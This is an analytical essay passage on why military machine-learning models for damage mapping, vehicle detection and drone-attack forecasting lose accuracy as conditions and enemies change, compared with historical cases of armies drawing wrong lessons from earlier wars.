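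The study closest to a direct test between wars is *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (Racek, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its method also uses Sentinel-1 and needs no training. It measures the similarity between two radar images taken 12 days apart and calculates how unlikely a sudden drop in similarity would be if nothing had happened to the building. The user has to choose how unlikely a drop must be to count as destruction, and the researchers reused this cut-off in different places.

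The cut-off that worked best for the accidental 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour found 43% of the 93 buildings in the centre of Mariupol that the UN had confidently labelled as destroyed. A cut-off chosen for Mariupol found 62%, with somewhat more false alarms, and raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.65. Nothing else changed, so the Beirut cut-off alone made the method miss about 18 more of the 93 buildings.

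They then used Mariupol's cut-off in Gaza. Before the war there, the method wrongly flagged only about 0.02% of buildings in an average 12-day period. Its estimates of the share of buildings destroyed were close to the UN's at first, at 4.3% against 4.4% in late November 2023. By the end of March 2024 it had counted 10.7%, while the UN's figure for 1 April was 15.4%.

Racek and colleagues expected their method to undercount destroyed buildings in Gaza. They had chosen its cut-off on data in which only about 1% of the examples were destroyed buildings. A strict cut-off is useful when destruction is that rare, because false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. Destruction in Gaza soon became far more common, and the same cut-off missed too much of it. This is label shift again, and it affected a method that had no training data to bias it.

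Another estimate also suggests that the method undercounted. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage* used deep learning to estimate that 44,305 of Gaza's 288,000 buildings, or about 15%, were destroyed as of 2 March 2024. Racek and colleagues' estimate for 4 March was 10.3%. The deep-learning figure may not be independent of the UN's, because such models are often trained on UN labels.

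Getting the total number of destroyed buildings right is weaker evidence that a method works than identifying the right buildings. A method that misses 1,000 destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 1,000 intact ones will get the total exactly right, but repair crews using its map would go to 1,000 wrong addresses. The total is enough to estimate the cost of rebuilding. But an army deciding whether to strike a building again, or an investigator documenting an attack on a hospital, needs to know about that particular building, and Dietrich and colleagues warn that their radar maps cannot confirm damage to individual buildings.

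## What happens when the enemy adapts?

When drones keep finding their lorries, soldiers drive at another hour, take another road or hide the lorries better. An enemy changes whatever is getting its soldiers killed, so the better a model works, the stronger the enemy's reason to break the pattern it relies on. The enemy can do this without knowing that a model exists, because it only needs to know where its losses are. Bad weather can also reduce a model's accuracy, but it doesn't change in response to the model, and neither does a ruined building that someone maps.

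Economists have faced this problem too. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that statistics and economic theory alone could not forecast the economy, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and thereby change the outcome. Morgenstern thought this made forecasting social events different from forecasting natural ones.

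Forecasts of enemy action tend to become wrong once an army acts on them, because the army is trying to stop the enemy from succeeding. Similarly, if an app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and the traffic gets heavier. Keeping a military forecast secret helps only partly, since the enemy can still see how the army responds to it, such as by setting an ambush.

### A forecast that spoils itself

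Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that the later survey builds on, brought this idea into machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that using a model has no effect on the data it will meet. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once people act on a model with those settings. The error that matters is the error on D(θ), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split into two parts:

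error in use = error on the old data + change in error caused by the reaction

A good held-out test estimates a model's error before the enemy adapts to it. Records collected before anyone used the model, however many there are, contain no information about the error that adaptation adds.

The usual response is to retrain. Suppose an enemy's supply convoys can take a north road or a south road, and past records show 80% of them on the north road. An army forecasts the north road's share and divides its patrol drones between the roads accordingly. The convoys split evenly when the forecast is 50%. Each point the forecast rises above that drives some convoys off the north road, 0.6 points of them if the enemy reacts mildly and 1.2 if it reacts strongly. After each round, the army retrains on the latest round's data:

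| Round | Forecast, mild reaction | Actual share | Forecast, strong reaction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 80% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 61% | 14% | 93% |
| 3 | 61% | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| 4 | 44% | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 54% | 48% | 100% | 0% |

When the enemy reacts mildly, the forecasts settle towards an even split. When it reacts strongly, retraining makes the forecasts worse until they are wrong about every convoy. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In this example, the limit is one point of movement in the data for each point of change in the forecast.

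*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of step-by-step learning methods converges no matter how the data change in response. In this example, an army that forecast the average of all past rounds, instead of only the last one, would approach 50% even against the strong reaction.

A forecast of 50% would then be exactly right but useless for deciding which road to watch. The army might still benefit if, for example, the south road is longer and the convoys now use it half the time instead of a fifth. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of effect on the data "steering". Accuracy scores don't measure it, so they are not a reliable guide to how useful a military forecaster is.

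The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model again always produces the same data. This assumption fails when the enemy remembers earlier deployments. For example, the convoys would not return to the road they used last year just because the army redeployed last year's model.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas wrote about a similar problem in governments' use of models fitted to past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could increase employment by raising inflation. Lucas argued that such relations depend on what people expect. If a government raised inflation on purpose, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear. He wanted economists to model what a policy leaves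 unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to work out from that how people would behave.

According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, a high-ranking Ukrainian officer reported that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk when rain or fog hampered Ukrainian drones, compared with no more than 10 otherwise. A model trained on such records could learn to expect larger infiltrations in fog. That pattern would weaken if Ukraine fielded drones that worked well in fog, and it might not exist in a war with few drones. A model that included the number of drones watching the city would be more likely to predict correctly in both cases, because it would account for why the Russians move in fog.

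### Cages, camouflage and older pictures

Armies also change what their equipment looks like, though usually more slowly than they change their routes. Russian crews often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage structures to their vehicles. CEPA, an American think tank, warned in 2026 that a model trained on older data may not recognize a tank with these modifications. Crews fit cages mainly to keep explosives away from the hull, so the effect on detectors may be largely accidental.

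Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles without cages but only 50% of those with them. If crews fit cages to 60% of their vehicles, the detector's overall hit rate falls to 66%, but it still scores 90% on held-out pictures taken before the change. These figures are invented because there seem to be no published hit rates for vehicles with and without cages.

Destroying the vehicles a detector finds can lower its hit rate, even if the enemy changes nothing. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles that are easy to see and 50% of those that are well hidden. If there are 50 of each, the first search finds 70. If the army destroys all 70, 5 easy vehicles and 25 hidden ones are left, and a second search with the same detector will find about 57% of them.

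Retraining on recent footage helps only if the footage includes labelled examples of what the old model missed. If annotators mostly check vehicles that the detector has already flagged, modified vehicles will make up only about 45% of the new training set, even though they make up 60% of the vehicles at the front. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) names predictive policing as another field with this kind of feedback loop. Police patrol a neighbourhood because a model predicts crime there, they record more crime because they are present, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

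Decoys create the opposite problem, since they look like equipment that isn't there. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that neural networks on Ukrainian drones help distinguish decoys by comparing an object's shape, surface and engine heat. Using several cues should help, because the enemy then has to imitate all of them to fool the model. How long this works depends on how much it costs to make decoys that do so.

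### How quickly do Ukraine's models age?

Ukraine adds new training data every day, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* Deborah Fairlamb, a defence investor quoted by Euromaidan Press, considers this constant updating Ukraine's advantage over Western countries, which work with satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets. But developers may retrain a model far less often than they add data. There seems to be no public figure for how often Ukraine retrains its detectors, or for how much accuracy a detector loses each month without retraining. CEPA says innovation cycles at the front last months, or sometimes weeks, which gives at best a rough idea of how fast the models need to change.

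UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry put Avengers' detection rate at about 70% in 2025, and the ministry has since given 70% again. The matching figures could mean that retraining has kept pace with Russian changes almost exactly, or that the ministry is repeating an old result.

Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, has said that the share of drones hitting their targets is constantly falling, according to Euromaidan Press. He was referring to drones in general, most of which have human pilots, and jamming alone could explain much of the decline. But the decline does show that a technology can become less effective within one war even when its users keep improving it.

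Ukraine could measure how much a detector's accuracy drops in a year by running a year-old detector and a current one on the same new footage. The result would matter most to foreign partners. If a Danish or British company trains a model on the platform and builds it into its own product, the model starts to become outdated as soon as the company stops updating it. If the next war begins five years later, the model will rely on five-year-old data about an army that has kept changing.

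### A forecaster of drone attacks

Models that predict an enemy's behaviour are more exposed to its reactions. Ukraine is investing in such models, and predicting enemy movements is one of four main tasks of its new military AI centre, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Creates UK-Backed A1 AI Hub to Develop EW-Resistant Drones*.

InternetUA's *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії* (2026) describes two models that Ukraine and NATO presented in Vilnius in October 2026. One of them, Model 13, uses past data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to forecast Russian drone use near the front line. It predicts how intensively Russia will use drones, the likely areas and times, and the types of drone.

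The developers checked Model 13 on real data, refined it and prepared it for integration into the Ukrainian forces' situational awareness systems, according to Алєксєєв (2026), in *Україна та НАТО розробили штучний інтелект для прогнозування атак дронів*, citing the General Staff. If they refined it in response to the check, the version that goes into service differs slightly from the one they checked and needs a fresh test on later data. The public accounts give no accuracy figure. 24 Канал's *Україна спільно з НАТО розробила ШІ-моделі для атак дронів і артилерії* (2026) says only that the model makes its predictions "with high probability". None of the accounts mentions a test outside this war.

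Even a perfect score on past attacks wouldn't show how Russian drone crews would react to Model 13's forecasts, because there were no forecasts to react to at the time. Once Ukraine uses the model to position jammers and interceptors, the crews have a reason to fly elsewhere. The forecasts also become harder to score. If Russia calls off an attack because the defenders were ready for it, a correct forecast will be recorded as a false alarm. If Ukraine moves sensors to an area where the model predicts drones, the sensors will record more drones there, and the model will seem more accurate than it is.

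Past data also becomes outdated for other reasons. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) describes how Russia has "drastically altered" its use of drones since the start of the war, with a sharp rise in the number of attack drones launched at Ukrainian cities and infrastructure. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, reports a Ukrainian air defence commander's concern that Russia is increasingly using AI to plan such attacks. If AI chooses routes and times that human planners would not have chosen, records of their habits will be a poor guide to future attacks.

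Model 32, the second of the two, helps plan artillery operations. Its inputs are a unit's tasks, weapons, ammunition, firing positions and any operational restrictions. It first removes plans that are infeasible given logistics, ballistics and the area each weapon can affect, then ranks the rest. The defence ministry expects it to shorten planning and reduce the need to compare options by hand. Ukrainian forces have a prototype for testing.

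The first step would probably transfer better than the second. Shells follow the same physics in any country, so another army could reuse the first step after entering the data for its own guns. The second step ranks plans, and how good a plan is depends partly on how quickly the enemy finds and shells the guns. Against an enemy with fewer drones, a plan that Model 32 ranks low for Ukraine might be the best one.

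NATO has explicitly claimed that a model can transfer to a new field. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a model that analyses patterns in Russian force movements and will become part of DELTA. Talia Beech originally built it to study where endangered birds concentrate and how many there are, and says "the underlying science was transferable". NATO has not said whether this model is related to Model 13.

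The mathematics used to estimate the number and density of birds may well work for soldiers, but soldiers, unlike birds, can change their habits to spoil a count. The announcement presents the model as a "cognitive signal" to Russian forces that NATO can monitor and understand their activity. If this attempt to influence Russian commanders works, they will start to move their forces differently, which could make the model's past data less useful.

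### Why new outbreaks are hard to forecast

Academic researchers were forecasting conflict before armies had drone archives, and they have data from many wars. The best-known system, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), is run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. It forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for small squares of the map. Because it is trained on decades of records from many countries, it does not depend on a single environment.

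Violence tends to continue where it already is, so a forecaster can get a high score without predicting any change. Suppose 100 of 1,000 districts were violent last month. This month 90 of those are still violent, and violence breaks out in 9 of the 900 peaceful ones. The rule "same as last month" is right about 981 districts, or 98%, and correctly identifies 90 of the 99 violent ones. But it misses all nine outbreaks, when a warning would have been most useful.

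The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use the term "the hard problem" for forecasting violence in places with no recent history of it. Outbreaks there are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from and its false alarms easily outnumber its correct warnings. Mueller and Rauh found that the topics of news reports become more useful in these cases, where past violence provides little information.

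A long record of violence can also mislead. By January 2022, low-level fighting in the Donbas had been going on for almost eight years. A model that relied on recent deaths would have correctly rated eastern Ukraine as violent, but it would have predicted more of the same and missed the much larger war that began the next month.

Model 13's results could conceal the same weakness. Russia uses drones near the front every day, so a forecast that tomorrow will resemble today may be right most of the time. A score for Model 13 would mean little unless Ukraine also reported how well that simple forecast scores and how well the model predicts days when the pattern changes.

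### Does appearance transfer better than behaviour?

Models of appearance probably transfer better than models of behaviour. A commander can change a route with one order, while redesigning a tank takes years and replacing a fleet takes longer. Crews can add a cage to a tank, but it still has the same tracks and much the same engine heat. Different armies also use the same equipment, so pictures of a drone from one war can help find it in another. Ruslan Prylypko, of the Ukrainian drone group Aerorozvidka, told CEPA that a developer building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of examples of Shaheds from different angles. Those examples should be useful wherever Shaheds are launched, whatever the tactics.

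Project Maven's models recognized objects by appearance, yet they failed in Ukraine in 2022 even though Russia made no effort to fool them. A detector that labels pickups as military or civilian also depends on an assumption about how their drivers behave. That assumption can become wrong when the behaviour changes, a problem known as concept shift.

Some behaviour is also hard to change. Drones cannot fly beyond their range, and an armoured brigade needs fuel every day and bridges that can carry its vehicles. A model built on limits like these follows Lucas's advice and could outlast one that has memorized how a particular tank looked in 2024. An army can also carry its habits from one war to the next. A model of Russian tactics might be more useful to Denmark or Britain in a war with Russia than to a country fighting somebody else, though Russia's changes in drone use suggest that the model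 would still need frequent updates.

No published study directly compares detectors with attack forecasters. Ukraine has the data for a first comparison. It could train one of each on records up to the end of 2024, test both on each later month, and compare each with a version retrained on recent data. If the forecaster lost its advantage over simple rules within weeks while the detector performed nearly as well as its retrained version for a year, that would support the claim that forecasters go out of date faster, at least for this war.

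Until someone runs such a test, how hard a cue is for the enemy to change is probably a better guide to how long it will stay useful than whether it involves appearance or behaviour. A hull should therefore be a more durable cue than a coat of paint, and a drone's maximum range more durable than its crew's favourite hour of attack. Changes that an army makes for reasons other than evading detectors are harder to predict. For example, Russian crews would have reason to fit protective cages even if Ukraine had no detectors.

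## When did armies learn the wrong lesson from the last war?

Armies applied lessons from one war to the next long before they had models to train, and historians can compare those lessons with what happened afterwards. A lesson can fail because observers misread the war, or because conditions changed after they read it correctly. The cases below include both kinds of error, and in most of them someone had reported the right answer beforehand.

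### Manchuria, 1904–05

Japan and Russia fought from February 1904 to September 1905, mostly in Manchuria, and every great power sent officers to watch. The officers saw trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and heavy artillery, much as armies would use them ten years later. The historian Robert Citino writes for HistoryNet that Japanese infantry charged nine times in a day at Nanshan, a ring of fortified hills, and lost nearly 5,000 men. In their first assault on the naval base of Port Arthur, the Japanese suffered more than 18,000 casualties and captured only a few outlying forts.

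But the Japanese kept winning. The Russians abandoned Nanshan the same day, surrendered Port Arthur in January 1905 and retreated from Mukden in March, after a battle involving about 600,000 men. Citino argues that to a diligent European staff officer in 1910, victory would have seemed to go to the side that kept attacking and could stand the losses. Michael Howard's *Men against Fire* (1984) likewise describes European armies that knew how deadly modern fire was and relied on morale to carry their soldiers through it.

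The French and British armies misread the Russo-Japanese War despite studying it closely. According to the Japanese historian Tachikawa, the French General Staff wrote up its lessons in 16 notes between December 1905 and March 1907. Philip Towle's paper in Lone and Towle's *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (1998) describes a British effort to study the war that was larger than for any other foreign war. Several British officers, on both sides of the front, reported that infantry had started to spread out to survive machine-gun fire, which matched what their own army had learned in South Africa a few years earlier. Conservative officers at home preferred to credit Japanese courage and outflanking marches, and their view gradually prevailed in the years after the war.

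The cavalry had also fought mainly on foot. Most of the observers blamed this on poor horsemen or unsuitable ground, which let them avoid concluding that the cavalry charge was finished. Towle thought that General Montagu Gerard, who watched from the Russian side, saw more clearly than many colleagues where warfare was heading. Gerard died during the campaign, and the army never printed his reports.

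Two conditions that had helped the Japanese were missing on the Western Front in the First World War. At Liaoyang and Mukden they had dislodged the Russians by marching around them, but by the end of 1914 the trenches in France and Belgium ran from the Swiss border to the sea, leaving no open flank. The Russians had also been quick to retreat. Citino notes that the Japanese attacks did less to force a retreat than to make Russian commanders inclined to order one. An officer who credited the victories to Japanese spirit therefore missed that they depended partly on the Russians' readiness to retreat, which another army might not share.

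In the decade before 1914, the French army adopted a doctrine that relied on superior morale to make up for deficiencies in equipment. Petteri Jouko attributes the doctrine's failure mainly to the firepower on both sides. The stalemate that followed lasted almost four years.

French generals knew about some of their army's deficiencies. In *Strategic Thinking*, the historian Eugenia Kiesling (2010) writes that Joseph Joffre, who became the army's commander-in-chief, had pressed since 1910 for howitzers to match Germany's. When parliament finally paid for 220, the artillery branch cut the order to 36. In January 1914 Joffre nevertheless gave the army's senior council a positive report on the artillery, which he later defended as necessary for morale. A reader of that report would have thought the army was unaware of a problem its commander had complained about for four years.

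Historians still disagree about how badly the observers did. According to Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For?*, Jonathan Bailey, a historian and retired British general, made the war his case study of the "pathology of lessons learned" in 2006, asking why armies failed to use what they had seen. Citino finds it "laughable" to say that the generals failed to note the lessons. Towle's evidence partly supports both views. Detailed facts about firepower reached London, but officers could fit them to more than one conclusion, and Japan's victories also supported the more comfortable one.

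The Royal Navy drew better lessons from the same war. Captain Pakenham, who watched the fighting from the Japanese fleet, reported that ships were hitting each other at very long range and that firing improved once each gun crew aimed for itself. Admiral John Fisher, who was planning the battleship *Dreadnought*, accepted the first point and rejected the second. He also rejected the American naval historian Alfred Mahan's claim that the battle of Tsushima had shown speed to be unimportant. Towle judges Fisher right each time, because effective gunnery in the First World War was always under central control. But Fisher's critics could fairly say that he was picking the parts of the reports that suited him, as the army's conservatives were.

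### France, 1918–40

After the First World War, the French army assumed that any future war would resemble the later stages of the last one, according to History of War's review of Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster*. Early French attacks had failed with heavy casualties, while later ones with careful preparation and massed artillery had succeeded, so French officers concluded that modern firepower required tight control. Small Wars Journal describes the resulting doctrine, *bataille conduite* or methodical battle, in which units moved from one line on the map to the next on a strict timetable. In defence, fire was meant to weaken an attacker before a massive counter-attack defeated him. The timetable kept the infantry within range of its artillery, but a unit that saw an unexpected opening had to wait. The army spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923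 and 1939.

By 1940 the Germans had tank divisions with radios, and aircraft that could bomb a defender's guns and railways. They attacked on 10 May, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later. French commanders who followed their planned timetable often gave orders about positions the Germans had already passed. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

In 1938 the French general Prételat, whose army held the Sedan sector, ran a map exercise in which German tanks came through the Ardennes forest. According to Kiesling, the Germans in the exercise crossed the Meuse after 60 hours, only three hours slower than the actual German army two years later. Prételat ended his report to Paris by asking for one more infantry division, artillery ammunition, medical units and a gas decontamination company. He hinted at larger questions about French strategy but did not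 ask them.

The traditional explanation for France's defeat in 1940 is that the French were refighting 1918. Colonel Goutard, a French officer quoted in American Heritage's *Excess Caution*, wrote that the surprise came "because our ideas were inherited from 1918". Doughty rejects the simple version of this explanation in *The Seeds of Disaster*. According to The Cove's review, he argues that the French army had money, experimented seriously with using tanks, infantry and artillery together, and arrived at a logical doctrine, but failed mainly because command was too centralized and tactics too rigid. Another review of the book, the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The seeds of disaster* (2019), adds that the French were open to debate and foresaw the importance of the tank. Douglas Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, goes further and blames the execution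 of the doctrine, not the doctrine itself.

Kiesling objects that France had few better options. According to a 2015 blog review of Kiesling's book *Arming Against Hitler*, French governments lasted about six months on average, so long-term programmes were hard to start. From 1928 to 1935 conscripts served for only a year, and in a war the army would have to rely heavily on reservists. A doctrine that relied on junior officers to improvise would have been risky with soldiers who had so little training. Kiesling began research expecting to find incompetence, but concluded after more than a decade that good countries may make bad choices "because they are the only options open".

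This is a strong defence of simple, centralized tactics. It is a weaker defence of the communications budget, since France could have bought more radios without lengthening military service. It also doesn't explain Prételat's modest requests. Kiesling suggests an explanation for those: commanders avoid thinking about a threat they have no means to meet, and fill their time with problems they can solve. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because such a motive leaves few traces in the archives.

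### Spain, 1936–39

The Spanish Civil War was the first chance since 1918 to watch modern tanks and aircraft in a large European war. Germany and Italy fought for General Franco's Nationalists, and the Soviet Union helped the Republic. Britain, France and the United States stayed out and sent observers. The countries drew these main lessons:

| Country | About tanks | About air power |
|---|---|---|
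| Germany | Combine them with infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns | Attacks on armies can win a war sooner than attacks on factories |
| Soviet Union | Distribute them among infantry divisions | Give up heavy bombers and support ground troops |
| Britain | Well-placed anti-tank guns beat them | Fear for the cities, and do not use bombers to support troops |
| France | A prepared defence can stop them | Fear for the cities |
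| United States | Spain is poor ground for judging them | Keep the existing plans for bombing |

The British and the Germans had seen many of the same battles in the Spanish Civil War. Soviet-built T-26 tanks, fighting for the Republic, failed at Seseña in 1936 and at Fuentes de Ebro in 1937. Their commanders had sent them forward in small groups, without artillery preparation or proper radio links. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the British correctly saw that unsupported tanks were vulnerable, but were wrong to lose confidence in tanks as a result. The Germans, whose own small Panzer I had done badly against the T-26, worked on supporting their tanks and built heavier ones.

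Observers of the Spanish Civil War could not tell from the battles whether tanks had failed because all tanks were weak or because these were badly supported, since hardly anyone there had used large tank forces with good radios and close support. They needed examples of well-supported tanks, and the British and French armies could have produced some in their own exercises.

Soviet officers at first read the evidence correctly. They reported that tanks spread out among the infantry took heavy losses and achieved little, which supported the case for the large independent formations that Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky wanted. Then Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot as a traitor in June 1937, and it became dangerous to support his ideas. In 1939 the army broke up its large mechanized formations and gave the tanks to the infantry. It began rebuilding them after France fell, and was still doing so when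 Germany invaded in June 1941. Rehman calls this "voluntary amnesia", though the term understates how dangerous it was for officers to defend what they had learned.

Armies that fought in the Spanish Civil War did not always learn from it either. More than 80,000 Italians served in Spain, but whole divisions stayed there for long periods, so their experience spread slowly through the rest of the army. Officers filed combat reports that nobody analysed systematically. In 1940–41 the Italian army had the same problems with supply and coordination as at its defeat at Guadalajara in 1937. Germany's Condor Legion never had more than 6,000 men at once, but Germany rotated between 17,000 and 19,000 through it and had returning pilots teach other pilots.

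The bombing of Guernica frightened Britain and France most. People imagined London or Paris in its place, but Guernica was a small town, and the German air force of 1937 could not have levelled a large city, as the historian James Corum points out in a passage Rehman quotes. The war also produced evidence against panic. Fighters with adequate warning had made bombing much less effective over Madrid, and Spanish civilians had endured it better than many expected. Newspapers gave these findings much less space than the ruins.

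British air planners studied the Spanish Civil War closely and then set the results aside, though they have a reputation for ignoring it. Squadron Leader Brian Armstrong traces this through the Air Ministry's intelligence files in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 1937 a joint committee began to collect evidence on the air war under 103 sub-headings. Its instructions already contained the excuse for dismissing the results: the air forces in Spain were not those of "first-class powers", so the reports should avoid questions that evidence from Spain could not settle.

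One of the first reports found that low-flying attacks on troops had a considerable material effect and a still greater effect on morale. When the chiefs of staff discussed it in October 1937, Air Chief Marshal Newall called such attacks a "gross misuse" of aircraft. He noted that the Italians had been impressed enough to divert half their aircraft to these attacks. In July 1939 the deputy chiefs received five more reports. One found a case for designing a special aircraft to support troops, and noted that Germany already had one. The meeting changed nothing, and ten months later German dive-bombers helped German troops cross the Meuse.

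The caveat about first-class powers was partly reasonable, since many units in Spain were small and poorly trained. But the two sides assembled about 600 aircraft for the battle of Brunete in 1937, with over 200 fighting at once. More importantly, one of the air forces was Germany's, which the RAF expected to fight next. The committee had good evidence about a likely enemy's methods but discounted it because the rest of the war looked unfamiliar.

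British intelligence also had trouble finding out what was happening. Searle, in *Ideology and Total War*, quotes a War Office assessment from January 1937 admitting that figures for both sides were "largely a question of guesswork". Officers and other visitors preferred Franco's side of the front, so they saw less of the Republic's. Their reports often blamed military failures on the "Spanish temperament", which made it easy to dismiss those failures as irrelevant to British soldiers.

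Prominent commentators on the Spanish Civil War tended to find support for what they already believed. Basil Liddell Hart, the military correspondent of *The Times*, never went to Spain. He concluded that defence was now stronger than attack, which suited his existing view that Britain should not send an army to the Continent. J. F. C. Fuller, a retired general, a champion of tanks and a member of the British Union of Fascists, visited three times. He decided that the tanks, crews and terrain there were too unusual to teach anything about a European war. This was defensible, but it also let him dismiss evidence against his own theory. Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* notes that he kept favouring all-tank formations until his death in 1966, long after the Second World War had shown that tanks fought best alongside infantry and artillery.

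Tom Wintringham, a communist who was wounded twice fighting for the Spanish Republic, correctly concluded that tanks would not replace infantry. But in September 1939, after Germany's tanks had done well in Poland, he predicted that they would be much less useful against better-equipped enemies, and in October he predicted that determined infantry could stop a German breakthrough in the west. He had seen more combat in Spain than Fuller or Liddell Hart, but that experience did not help him foresee the German breakthrough of May 1940.

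### Israel, 1967–73

In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Its aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning, and its tanks then crossed the Sinai desert. Relying on aircraft and tanks seemed the obvious lesson, and it was largely correct for that war. According to Wavell Room, the victory cemented the Israeli army's faith in fighter-bombers and heavy tanks, and led it to neglect infantry, artillery and air defence.

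Egypt had more reason to change than Israel did. It could not expect to win a battle of movement or a contest in the air, so with Soviet help it prepared to avoid both. It built a dense belt of anti-aircraft missiles along the Suez Canal and gave its infantry rocket launchers and guided missiles that could hit a tank up to three kilometres away. It also limited its aim to crossing the canal and holding a strip of the far bank under the cover of the anti-aircraft missiles.

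Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Drawing on their experience in 1967, Israeli commanders rushed tanks at the Egyptian bridgeheads with little infantry or artillery. The tanks suffered heavy losses to soldiers with anti-tank missiles, whom their crews could hardly see. The aircraft that should have helped them ran into Egypt's belt of anti-aircraft missiles. Tanks and aircraft had supported each other in 1967, but now both were in trouble at the same time, and the army had too little artillery and infantry to deal with the anti-tank missile crews.

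Israel recovered within days. Modern War Institute's *Penetrate Disintegrate and Exploit* (2024) treats Israel's second-week counteroffensive as a model of large-scale manoeuvre. Israeli forces broke through the Egyptian line, drove tanks west across the canal and began destroying the air defences from the ground so that their aircraft could operate again. Anyone who had stopped watching after the first week would have wrongly concluded that the tank was finished.

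George Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli war*, argues that quick, decisive victories are especially hard to learn from, because armies seem to learn more from defeat. Egypt after 1967 fits this well, as does the contrast between France, which won in 1918, and Germany, which lost. Italy does not fit, because its army changed little after its soldiers lost badly at Guadalajara. Defeat gives officers a reason to ask questions, but an army learns from it only if someone wants the answers.

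Gawrych also points out that President Anwar Sadat achieved political success through a limited war, despite the military setback. Israel had prepared for an enemy who needed to defeat its army, but Sadat only needed to show that the situation could not continue. Skill with tanks would not have fully solved that problem for Israel.

### Two armies that learned better

The historians James Corum and Williamson Murray describe how Hans von Seeckt, who led Germany's much reduced army after its defeat in 1918, set up 57 committees of officers from December 1919 to study the war. He asked them which situations nobody had foreseen, how well pre-war ideas had dealt with them, what guidelines had come out of using the new weapons, and which problems still had no solution. The last question was perhaps the most useful, because it directed the army towards problems it might face in the next war instead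 of only recording what had worked in the last. Britain did not appoint a comparable committee until 1932.

The German officers concluded that attacks could succeed if infantry, artillery and other arms worked closely together and junior commanders could act without waiting for orders. The army wrote this into its new manuals of 1921 and 1923, while the peace treaty banned it from having tanks or military aircraft. When those arrived in the 1930s, officers could fit them into ideas they had already practised. Murray has shown that even after the quick victory over Poland in 1939, the high command collected critical reports from its units and spent the winter correcting faults.

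France and Germany both used the First World War to prepare for the next one. Germany's success in 1940 came partly from lessons of 1918 that still held. But the German committees studying that war dealt mostly with how to fight battles, and much less with supply, industry or whether Germany could win a long war. In 1941 the same army invaded the Soviet Union expecting a short campaign. Germany's lessons from the Spanish Civil War were also uneven. Armstrong notes that German bombers kept their weak defensive guns and had no armour, and that many Germans who fought in both Spain and the Second World War thought the experience in Spain had done more harm than good in the long run.

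The US Army's study of the 1973 war is a more modest success. The army had spent years fighting in Vietnam while the Soviet Union modernized its forces in Europe. General William DePuy, head of the army's new Training and Doctrine Command, sent officers to Israel to walk the battlefields and talk to the commanders. They reported that accurate long-range weapons had made the battlefield far more deadly, that tanks, infantry, artillery and air defence needed one another, and that well-trained crews could beat better equipment.

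In 1976, DePuy's staff put these findings into a new manual for defending West Germany against a Soviet attack. West Germany had more towns and forests than the Sinai, and the Soviets could send wave after wave of fresh divisions. Under the manual's method, active defence, troops would shift quickly to block the main thrust. Many officers objected openly in military journals that this was too defensive and did not deal with the later waves. In 1982 the army replaced it with AirLand Battle, a doctrine that added attacks deep behind the enemy's front.

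The army's first set of lessons was partly wrong, and it found this out without losing a war. It had stated its conclusions clearly enough for people to criticize them, and the critics kept their careers, unlike Tukhachevsky's followers. The war it eventually fought, against Iraq in 1991, was easier than the one it had prepared for. Iraq had Soviet equipment but no fresh armies to send in behind the first, and the fighting took place in a desert. The victory shows that the doctrine worked in conditions much like those of 1973, but it is weak evidence of how the doctrine would have done in Germany.

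### Do generals always fight the last war?

The saying that generals always fight the last war fits Israel in 1973 well and France in 1940 partly. It fits the British in the 1930s badly, because they gave too little weight to the most recent war, in Spain. Before 1914, armies took the attacker's victories in Manchuria seriously but gave less weight to the reasons for them. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* jokingly suggests that the French might have come up with something like the German attack if they had been two wars behind instead of one, because before 1914 they had been the strongest advocates of the offensive.

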